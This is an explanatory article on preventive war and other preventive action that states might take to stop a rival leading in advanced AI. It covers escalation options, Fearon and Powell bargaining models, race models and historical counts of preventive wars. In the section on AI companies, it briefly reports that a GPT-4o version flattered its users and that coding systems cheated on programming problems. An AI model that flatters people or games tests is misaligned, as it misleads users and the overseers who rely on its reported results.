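# Preventive war and other preventive action to stop a rival from leading in advanced AI

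## What preventive action is and the forms it could take

Preventive action is any step that a state takes now to stop or slow a gain in power that it expects a rival to make later. It ranges from refusing to sell the rival certain machines to starting a war. Many modern cases have been aimed at nuclear weapons programmes. In recent years security analysts have asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could prompt the same behaviour, especially between the United States and China, which lead its development. They worry that leaders in Washington or Beijing may come to believe that whichever country first builds a sufficiently capable AI will dominate the others. A government that believed this and expected to come second would have a motive to interfere while it still could. Theorists of war call the underlying problem a power shift, meaning an expected change in what each side could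 win by fighting.

### Prevention and preemption

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the US research organisation RAND, defines the violent forms of preventive action in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A preventive attack, in his definition, uses armed force or related means such as cyberattack to weaken an adversary before an expected or possible conflict, or to remove a threat altogether. The definition excludes the normal tools of peaceful competition, so wrecking a rival's computers would be a preventive attack but banning chip sales to it would not, though both are preventive action. Preventive war is a narrower category, in which a state goes to war because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack more broadly than that, which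 suits AI because most of what one state might do to another's AI programme would fall well short of war.

A preemptive attack is motivated by a different fear, that the other side is about to strike. If a country sees its neighbour fuelling and arming bombers and hits the airfield that night, it is acting preemptively. If the neighbour is only building an aircraft factory, which in five years will give it the stronger air force, and the country bombs the factory, it is acting preventively, because the neighbour was not about to attack. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, whereas a merely preventive one usually is not.

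Writers on AI often confuse prevention with preemption. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a commentary on deterrence, uses "preemptive action" for one state disabling another's AI project before anyone can turn the result into a weapon, which is prevention by the definitions above. The distinction matters legally, because a government that bombed a datacentre would have reason to call it preemption, which is easier to defend in law.

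### What a state would be afraid of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of important tasks, a definition close to the one in Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance. Mueller's stricter definition also requires that the system be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help. Self-improvement matters because an AI that speeds up its own development might turn a short lead into a very long one, whereas one that only equals competent office workers makes a country richer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes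 how this could lead to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI and could arrive quickly because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

The prize, for those who believe in it, is a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Mueller has sorted the hopes of AGI's advocates into four capabilities, which his chapter lists:

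- military and cyber power against which other states could not protect themselves
- defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth explosive enough to change the distribution of power between states
- tools for manipulating an adversary's political system

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* illustrates irresistible cyber power with an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defences that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike".

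No country has such a lead, and there are decent reasons to doubt that AGI would provide one. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection as Mueller that a nuclear power with well-arranged forces would keep its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a first attack. Nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movement and other ways of delivering a bomb. CNAS argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and weapons, and might sometimes fail.

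Fearon may well be right about the weapons, but governments act on what they expect. Mueller holds that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress toward it. His earlier paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (July 2025), finds that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act early especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a large gamble against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

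### The parts of an AI programme

A rival could act against an AI programme at many points. Mueller names labs, chip foundries, datacentres, power plants and transmission lines, factories that make products containing AI, the models, and people ranging from researchers to investors.

Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run their models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Companies house these chips by the thousand in large datacentres, which are expensive, immobile and hard to hide. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. A large share of these chips come from Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so a developer can depend heavily on a foreign plant that its government does not control. Datacentres also need a large, uninterrupted supply of electricity. When the supply fails, the chips stop running even if they are undamaged.

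The finished model is a set of files containing the numbers, known as weights, that training produced. Anyone who copies the files has the model without having paid to train it. Deleting them does the owner much less harm than copying them, provided the owner kept a copy elsewhere. The researchers are another possible target, because they know what worked and what failed and can repeat the work in a new building. A rival might recruit, bribe, frighten or, at the extreme, kill them.

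These parts recover at very different speeds. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but a datacentre takes far longer to replace, and an advanced chip factory takes years. Damage to one site also matters less if a country has many. The US AI sector is large, and much of it is duplicated across several private companies. Mueller mentions this as a reason why Washington would find it hard to make the sector vulnerable, even if it wanted to do so to reassure Beijing.

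### The options in order of severity

*Heeding the Risks* classifies what a state might do when a rival seems about to win the race for advanced AI, and gives most attention to preventive action. Two scales from Mueller's later chapter help rank the options: how destructive and outrageous an act is, and how easily the victim can establish who did it (attribution). A government would also want to know how much each option would cost and how long its effect would last.

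The mildest course is to race harder. A state can put more money into its own developers, cut regulation and accept less safety testing. This is preventive action only in the loosest sense, because it denies the rival the lead but leaves its programme intact. Much of it happens in the open. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who recount this, see little sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. Racing also risks accidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that hurried military uses of AI could threaten nuclear forces and their command systems, making nuclear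 powers quicker to react to ambiguous warnings.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, disagrees about speed. She thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI leads to miscalculation, and her chapter suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. That depends on the transparency, which rivals in a hurry have little reason to provide. The benefit of racing also lasts only until the other side catches up.

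Export controls, the mildest measure that acts on the rival directly, legally limit the sale or transfer of goods and technology to named countries or buyers. They are public because companies have to know the rules. The state imposing them loses sales and risks economic retaliation. Their effect lasts until the rival finds another supplier, smuggles what it needs or learns to make it, which can take years for advanced chips. CNAS wants the US government to ensure that US resources and technology do not aid China's AI development.

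Espionage shrinks a rival's lead by copying its models or training methods, but it doesn't slow the rival down. Spying costs far less than training a frontier model, and the victim may never notice. The gain fades as the victim builds better models, so the thief has to keep stealing. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. Mueller thinks theft might be better for China than any attack, because China could let US companies develop the technology, then take the results and try to put them to better use. If China followed that plan, sabotaging the American lead would hurt China too, because it would damage the technology China meant to copy.

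A state crosses into preventive attack when it uses covert sabotage or cyberattacks. Mueller describes sabotage as running from the "explosively overt to deeply subtle", and he counts assassination among the possible means. Some of these methods would require very little of the attacker, so they might seem worth trying even with a poor chance of success. They may also stay hidden, which weakens any threat of retaliation. But an operation small enough to deny will often be too small to do lasting harm, and one that does real harm invites an investigation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would eliminate a rival's programme. Others expect more of them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole AI dominance, states would start with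 cyberattacks on datacentres and might go on to physical strikes.

A state might instead threaten the rival, telling it in public or in private to halt a project or suffer the consequences. If the threat works, the state gives up almost nothing. If it fails, the state must either back down or carry it out, and Mueller observes that recent US and Russian leaders have repeatedly backed down. Specifying exactly what would trigger the consequences can strengthen a threat, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. It would also be hard to verify that the rival had stopped an AI project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an outsider would need intrusive access to tell them apart. The rival would comply only as long as both the threat and the inspections lasted.

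Limited strikes, most likely with long-range missiles, would leave no doubt about who attacked. Mueller judges that no state could bomb US AI facilities anonymously, and that crippling such a large sector would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks". The attacker would therefore have to expect retaliation, and would gain a delay that lasts until the victim rebuilds, perhaps in better-protected places. The prospect of losing its own datacentres might not deter a country that was already losing the race. Mueller compares it to a chess player willing to give up a rook for the opponent's queen.

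This option has entered public debate in Washington. The CNAS report urges US policymakers to use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The press focused on its discussion of bombing, as the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, shows. But Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, in a passage that the French technology site Developpez.com quotes in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

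General war is the most extreme form of preventive action. Only the defeat of a rival could put a lasting end to its AI programme, and defeating a nuclear power is nearly impossible. Fearon judges it extremely difficult to invade and conquer a state whose nuclear forces are in good order, and the attacker could lose its own cities. Because governments can see this, Mueller expects great-power war to remain the easiest kind of conflict to deter. He expects smaller attacks to be harder to deter because they look safer and are easier to conceal. A smaller attack can still grow into a war that neither side intended. Not every attack on an AI site would be preventive. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might hit the other's datacentres to weaken its war effort.

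### Stopping a rival's AGI and keeping a monopoly

A state could attack to prevent a rival's monopoly on AGI or to preserve its own. In the first case, a country that is behind strikes the leader before the leader reaches AGI. In the second, a country that already has AGI strikes those still working on it. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, but think the second case is more likely than the first.

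The country that is behind would have to attack on the basis of a forecast, using ordinary weapons against a technology that nobody has yet seen, while the country with AGI would know what it has and might be able to use it in the attack. This distinction assumes that everyone can tell when AGI has arrived. CNAS divides the race into four phases (both states pursuing AGI, one on the cusp, one in possession, both in possession) but warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. Two governments could then disagree about which phase they were in, and each might believe that the other was about to pull away.

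The United States and China are both still pursuing advanced AI, and the gap between them is small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated in late summer 2026 that the US led in frontier models by a matter of months, and in December the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Even a short delay could therefore change who is in front. If an attack set US developers back half a year, China might catch up; the same delay to Chinese developers would lengthen the US lead but not make it permanent. The estimate is uncertain, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues stress, and measurements of what it can do are imprecise. Both the narrow gap and the uncertainty about it affect how likely a government is to choose each of these steps, from racing harder to general war.

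## Formal models of fighting and of racing when a rival may pull ahead

Two rivals separated by a narrow gap may turn to racing, sabotage or war, depending partly on what each government thinks it would gain and lose. Game theorists have tried to model that calculation. Their models of fighting come from political science and predate the AI debate, while most of their models of racing are recent and deal with AI directly.

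### Why states fight when they could bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so if two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that ending without fighting. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 50 from a war and the weaker 30, so any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops states from finding such a division.

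Part of his answer is private information. States know things about their own forces that their rivals don't, and they have reason to exaggerate their strength, because a state that looks stronger gets a better deal. Revealing a real advantage can also weaken it. For example, a government that had found a way into its rival's military networks couldn't prove it without helping the rival close the hole.

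The more important explanation here is the commitment problem, a rising state's inability to bind itself not to exploit its later strength. A rising state would gladly promise to be moderate later to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But no authority above states can enforce that promise, and once the rising state is stronger, it will do better by demanding more. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless.

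In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks mainly to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, rather than because it fears invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to gain leverage over a country that relied on that oil. This motive for war does not require either side to misread the other's intentions. A Chinese government could be sure that the United States would never attack it unprovoked and still dread bargaining over Taiwan or trade if only the United States had AGI.

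Fearon suggests that if states can transfer the sources of military power, a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He thinks the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" worked this way. AI might suit such transfers better than territory does, because a developer can hand over a copy of a model and keep its own. But few governments would want to help a rival catch up.

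Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. He supposes that fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever the two states are dividing, and that the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go up by an amount Δ. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers war when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

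If a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a jump of 12 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to provoke one. If it would destroy a fifth, the jump has to exceed 25 points. The threshold applies to each period separately. When war would destroy a fifth, a rival that gained 40 points at once would provoke a war. If it gained them in four steps of ten, the declining state would do better at each step to take the concessions on offer than to fight.

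How AGI arrives therefore matters. If AI adds a little to a country's power each year, Powell's condition may never hold, however far ahead the country eventually gets. It is most likely to hold if AI crosses some threshold and the balance of power shifts sharply.

Powell applies the same reasoning to bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips would be a modern example. Such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power slightly, but a single concession that makes the rival much stronger can. Powell also considers prizes that nobody can divide, as a monopoly on AGI might seem to be. Two states could settle even an indivisible prize by drawing lots, with each state's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the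 losses of fighting. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result, which is again the commitment problem.

### A condition for preventive attack

A simple version of Fearon's calculation, with two probabilities added for uncertainty, shows what matters for AI. Two states dispute something worth 1 today and F over all later periods combined. The declining state would win a share p by fighting now. If it lets the power shift happen, it will hold a smaller share, q, afterwards. War would cause it losses of c, in the same units. An attack would stop the shift with probability s. The rival's programme would produce the shift, if not attacked, with probability r.

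Suppose the declining state waits. The most that its rival can do to buy it off is to concede everything today, which is worth 1. Later the declining state holds p if the shift was a false alarm and q if it was real, so waiting is worth

1 + F × [p − r × (p − q)]

If it attacks, it gets p today and pays c. Later it holds p, except where the shift was real and the attack failed to stop it:

p − c + F × [p − r × (1 − s) × (p − q)]

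Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of attacking shows that an attack pays when

r × s × F × (p − q) > (1 − p) + c

The left side is the future share that the attack is expected to save. The right side is what the attacker loses by attacking, namely the concession it forgoes today and the cost of the war. When r and s both equal 1, this is Fearon's condition rearranged, provided that q is the least the declining state would later accept without fighting.

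Suppose a state would win 0.6 by fighting now and expects to hold 0.2 after the shift. Suppose also that F is 9, meaning its government values each period nine-tenths as much as the one before.

| Chance that an attack stops the shift (s) | Chance that the shift is real (r) | Expected saving | Attack pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
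| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A government with no doubts would accept a war whose losses were more than three times the value of everything in dispute today. If it thinks an attack has only a one in four chance of working, it should refuse any war whose losses would exceed half of that value. If it also thinks the danger is as likely as not to be imaginary, the limit drops to 5 percent, and hardly any war has losses that small. Because the doubts multiply, a few moderate ones together lower the limit as much as one overwhelming doubt.

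An attack that only delays the shift saves even less. If each period is a year, a guaranteed one-year delay saves 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. That is less than the 0.4 that the attacker gives up today, so the attack would not be worthwhile even if the war caused the attacker no further losses. A two-year delay saves about 0.68 and would justify a war with further losses of up to 0.28. Developers can rebuild datacentres, so a strike on an AI programme would probably achieve a delay at most. But if the attacker uses the extra year to reach AGI first, the shift it feared may never come.

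Covert sabotage changes the other side of the condition. If the rival never learns who did it, the saboteur can still collect today's concession, so the 0.4 drops out. The risk of war is also small, so c shrinks. In the last row of the table, covert sabotage would be worthwhile for any c below 0.45, nine times the limit for open war.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The algebra only shows which quantities matter and how they combine. Past attacks on weapons programmes give some idea of s, and intelligence agencies can try to estimate r, but p − q is a belief about a technology that does not exist yet. So people can agree on the mechanism and still disagree about how likely war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's article and argues that there is a significant risk of what it calls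 pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash cite the same article and judge the probability low.

### The effect of nuclear retaliation

For the United States and China, the largest item in c is nuclear retaliation. In the example, everything in dispute, now and in all later periods, is worth 10. Even if waiting meant losing every later share (q = 0) and the attack were certain to work, attacking would be worthwhile only if c were below 5. A nuclear exchange would destroy cities that were not part of the dispute, so c could easily be more than 10, and then no values of r, s and q would make the attack worthwhile. Powell's condition also can't be met if a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, because Δ would have to exceed 1 and a probability can't rise by more than 1.

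Not every attack would lead to a nuclear exchange, so a government would weight the loss from one by its probability. Suppose that loss is 100, ten times the value of everything in dispute. For the government with no doubts, a 3.2 per cent chance of an exchange cancels the gain from attacking. The threshold falls to 0.5 per cent with s at 0.25, and to 0.05 per cent with r at 0.5 as well. Leaders don't reason in such fine probabilities, and for one who had persuaded himself that the other side would never retaliate, the figures in the table would still apply.

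AGI could weaken this protection if leaders believed that it would let its owner disarm a nuclear rival, though Fearon argues in recent work that it would not. Leaders might also see losing the race as losing their country's independence. The cities would then be part of the dispute too, and F × (p − q) could grow to match c.

Nuclear weapons do much less to discourage smaller steps. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that arms races, sanctions and proxy conflicts are partial substitutes for war, and that states fight only when fighting is the most cost-effective of these options. On that view, a state facing a very high c still has a motive for preventive action, but turns to export controls, sabotage and racing instead of war. Coe adds that peace can be expensive too, and he explains the Iraq War by the costs of arming. Powell describes a related mechanism, in which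 a state fights because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An open-ended AI race could create some pressure of this kind, but its cost would have to be enormous to compare with that of a nuclear war.

### Uncertain intelligence and the timing of an attack

The worked example takes r as given, but a real government has to estimate it from intelligence, and its rival has some control over how good that intelligence is. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which states choose to make, rather than from economic growth. If the other side can see the investment perfectly, nobody fights, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing. If a state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its adversary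 knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Such a strike can make sense. In the second row of the table, where s is 1 and r is 0.5, an attack is worthwhile at any cost up to 1.4, although half of the attacks made on those terms would hit a programme that was never going to succeed.

This model doesn't fit AI well. Large datacentres are hard to hide, but companies build them for ordinary commercial reasons, so a satellite photograph of one is weak evidence of its purpose or of what the newest AI inside can do. Even when investment is visible, a threat of war deters it only if the threat is believable. If c includes a serious chance of nuclear war, a threat to fight over a datacentre isn't very believable, and two nuclear powers might watch each other invest without either being deterred.

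Better intelligence can make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. After Germany annexed Austria, British officials were deeply unsure how much Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Once that uncertainty had largely gone, Britain became more willing to fight, because it had concluded that Hitler wanted more than it could ever concede. Similarly, a government that became certain its rival was about to build AGI might act when it would have waited if it were unsure.

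Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how the decision to attack unfolds over time. One state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme while another watches its progress imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Waiting may avoid a war, since the programme may stall on its own. Much depends on luck in when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. That state may learn too late that its rival already has the bomb, or it may attack a programme that was further from success than it looked. In the model, delaying a programme or monitoring it better may also backfire by encouraging proliferation.

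Waiting until the last moment to act works only if a government can recognise that moment. There is no agreement on what the final stage before AGI would look like, and if AI is speeding up its own development, that stage may be too short to act in. A government watching a rival might feel it had to act early on weak evidence, or might find that it was too late.

In a separate article on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only where damaging conflict would otherwise follow, and that states are most likely to make one while the programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down the early deal and continue its programme. If AI works the same way, a rival offered a deal today to slow down will weigh it against the better offer it expects to get by continuing.

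### Racing and the choice of safety level

A government that decides against using force can still try to develop advanced AI before its rival does. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the danger of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the 2016 paper as a foundational framework for studying AI races.

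Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

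If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by g, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least g below the leader's. When the leader's safety level is L, the trailing team can expect a payoff of (1 − e) × L if it loses and slightly less than L − g if it cuts safety enough to win. It will therefore cut safety whenever L is greater than g ÷ e, so the leader has to keep L at or below g ÷ e to stay ahead.

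With an advantage of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that level to 0.4. A leader whose advantage is as large as the enmity between the teams can be perfectly safe.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger further. Teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to cut safety slightly, because a small cut can decide the race, which it probably won't when nobody knows who is ahead. Suppose that enmity between two teams is at its maximum and that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

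This is hard to reconcile with Sarah Kreps's hope that a more transparent race would be safer, and with Debs and Monteiro's result for perfect visibility. The disagreement is partly about what states can see. If they can see that a rival has begun a dangerous project, they can try to deter it or bargain over it, but seeing only how close the race is gives them a stronger reason to hurry.

Preventive action can change the ratio of advantage to enmity, and with it the safety level the leader can maintain. For example, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.8. If its rival sabotages it, cutting the advantage to 0.2, and the discovery of the sabotage raises enmity to 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. Export controls could raise or lower the ratio, since they may widen the leader's advantage but also make the two sides more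 hostile.

The percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the model assumes that every gain in speed brings an equal loss of safety, a simplification rather than a finding about AI. Abraham and colleagues criticize the model for leaving out the incentives behind each side's decision to invest.

### When racing stops being the dominant choice

Abraham and colleagues' own model has two countries, each of which develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss k, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers. Abraham and colleagues call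 this loss c, but this section uses k to distinguish it from the cost of war.

Racing is the dominant choice, meaning the better one whatever the other country does, as long as

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > k

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country facing a racer has a 25 per cent chance of winning. The left side is then 0.25 × (10 − 2), or 2.

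| What the two countries do | Payoff to each country if k = 1 | Payoff to each country if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a shared cost of 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they would have got 6 each by holding back. With a cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, so mutual restraint is stable, and it leaves both countries better off than if both accelerated.

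Mutual racing also remains stable, however great the shared harm. A country whose rival is already racing will suffer that harm whatever it does, so it may as well improve its chance of coming first. To avoid a race, each government therefore has to believe both that racing is dangerous and that the other is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

Much of this depends on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added more than 2 to the shared cost in the example, a country would do better to stay out of the race even after its rival had joined. The model also assumes that both governments have the same estimate of the danger. If their estimates differed, a government that put the cost at 1 would race against one that put it at 3, and the more worried government would then race too. Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions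 among the model's limitations.

A belief in a decisive strategic advantage raises A, the value of coming first. If A is 100 instead of 10, the cost at which racing stops being the dominant strategy rises from 2 to 24.5. Leaders who think the winner takes everything will therefore race despite dangers that would stop leaders who expect a modest prize.

### Repeated play and sabotage

Countries choose their pace of AI development repeatedly. Repetition generally helps cooperation, because a player who cheats in one round can be punished in a later one. This works if the game has no known last round and the players care enough about the future. AGI complicates cooperation because its arrival ends the game.

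Abraham and colleagues handle this by letting AGI arrive at random. Each round passes without AGI with probability n, and in the meantime both countries earn returns from ordinary progress. Let h be the return to each when both hold back and a the return to a country that races alone. If the countries pick a pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − n) ÷ n) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − k] < h − a

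With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, caution has to yield at least 1 more per round than racing alone does. If the chance is one in ten, 0.11 more is enough, so restraint is easier when AGI is likely to be further off.

But that assumes that caution earns more than racing until AGI arrives, and for companies selling AI products the opposite may well be true. Racing then brings a gain every round, and only a large shared harm can hold the countries back. Restraint is also harder to sustain when AGI is further off, because the gains are immediate and the harm is remote. With a harm of 3, the bracket becomes −1. Restraint then survives an interim gain from racing of up to 1 if AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, but only up to 0.11 if the chance is one in ten.

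Abraham and colleagues also try a punishment strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both race permanently. This can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if mutual restraint leaves them better off in the meantime than mutual racing. Each country would have to be able to detect that the other had sped up while there was still time for the punishment to hurt.

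Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows how peace can fail without a credible threat of later punishment. Each gunslinger would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. How long they expect to share the town makes no difference, because a man who has been shot can't retaliate. If AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival's threat of later punishment would not be credible either.

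Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, combines the study of racing and of attack by letting the players, the United States and China, sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' version, by contrast, repetition can support restraint. In Root's final version, cooperation could return in the form of nonproliferation as dangers that both countries share build up, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others or AI that does not do what its makers intended.

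A shared danger plays the same role in Root's games as k does in Abraham and colleagues' model. These models show that a government's estimate of the danger matters a great deal, but they can't establish how large the danger is or help the government estimate it.

### How AI companies have behaved

The race models predict that competitors will trade safety for speed, and the closest thing to a test of this is how AI companies behave. Miles Brundage collects some evidence in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. In 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. This roughly fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which restraint makes sense only while the rival is also restrained.

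Brundage also notes that by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months to test them. He accepts that companies may have got better at testing, but argues that they would then have fixed more of the known or easily found faults before release, and they did not. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding systems cheated on programming problems.

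RAND researchers estimated that the leading AI companies were years away from being able to defend themselves against sophisticated state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. This gap matters for preventive action because a poorly defended lab is easier to steal from or sabotage.

This evidence is only suggestive. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without competitors, and faults may come to light more often because more people use the products. The evidence is also about companies, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of development. In the United States, private firms have largely set that pace, and we can learn little about how the US government would respond to China from one American firm hurrying to beat another.

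## Counts of how often states have fought preventive wars

The formal models explain how an expected power shift could lead to war, but they don't measure how often one has. Political scientists have tried to count the cases, and their figures differ widely, largely because they counted different things. On one count, three quarters of the great power shifts since 1500 ended in war. But a leading scholar of preventive war cannot name any war that fear of a rival's rise was enough to cause by itself.

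### Preventive wars as a share of all wars

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, started from the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 with more than a thousand battle casualties. He inferred motives from existing databases rather than researching each war. The databases recorded which side attacked first and which side was "revisionist", meaning that it wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley reasoned that a state content with the status quo would attack a revisionist one only out of fear.

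| Attacker | Target | Wars | Pre-emptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo state | Revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Status quo state | Status quo state | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Status quo state | 53 | No |

Between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 wars were preventive, depending on how many of the 11 doubtful cases are counted. Lindley narrowed this range by comparing the strength of the attackers. In the 15 clear cases, the attacker held on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power, against 70 per cent in the 53 wars of aggression. The average for the doubtful cases works out at about 52 per cent, much closer to that of the clear cases, so he inferred that eight of the 11 were preventive. That makes 23 preventive wars, or 29 per cent of the total.

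I would not lean on the 29 per cent.

Lindley's count includes pre-emptive wars, because the databases do not record whether the target was about to attack. It leaves out preventive wars by revisionist states, because its rule treats any attack by a revisionist state on a status quo state as plain aggression. Some of the results are odd. For example, the Vietnam War is classed as pre-emptive or preventive, and Poland started the Second World War by one database's definition of the first military move. Lindley did not correct such cases because fixing only the ones he happened to notice could have skewed the result.

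Comparing the two sides' strength is also a doubtful way to identify preventive wars. Lindley takes an attacker's weakness as a sign that it was desperate, and so that the war was preventive. But Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, expects that weaker states will rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is still growing, because a state is more tempted to fight now if it is likely to win now. He treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception.

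### Prevention as a motive

Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers, prefers not to classify wars as preventive or not. Because most wars have several causes, he speaks instead of a preventive motive, which may matter a lot or a little in a given decision. If a war counted as preventive only when that motive alone was enough to cause it, he "can think of no empirical case that qualifies". Israel might not have attacked Egypt in 1956 without its fear of Egypt's new Czech weapons, but that war had other necessary causes.

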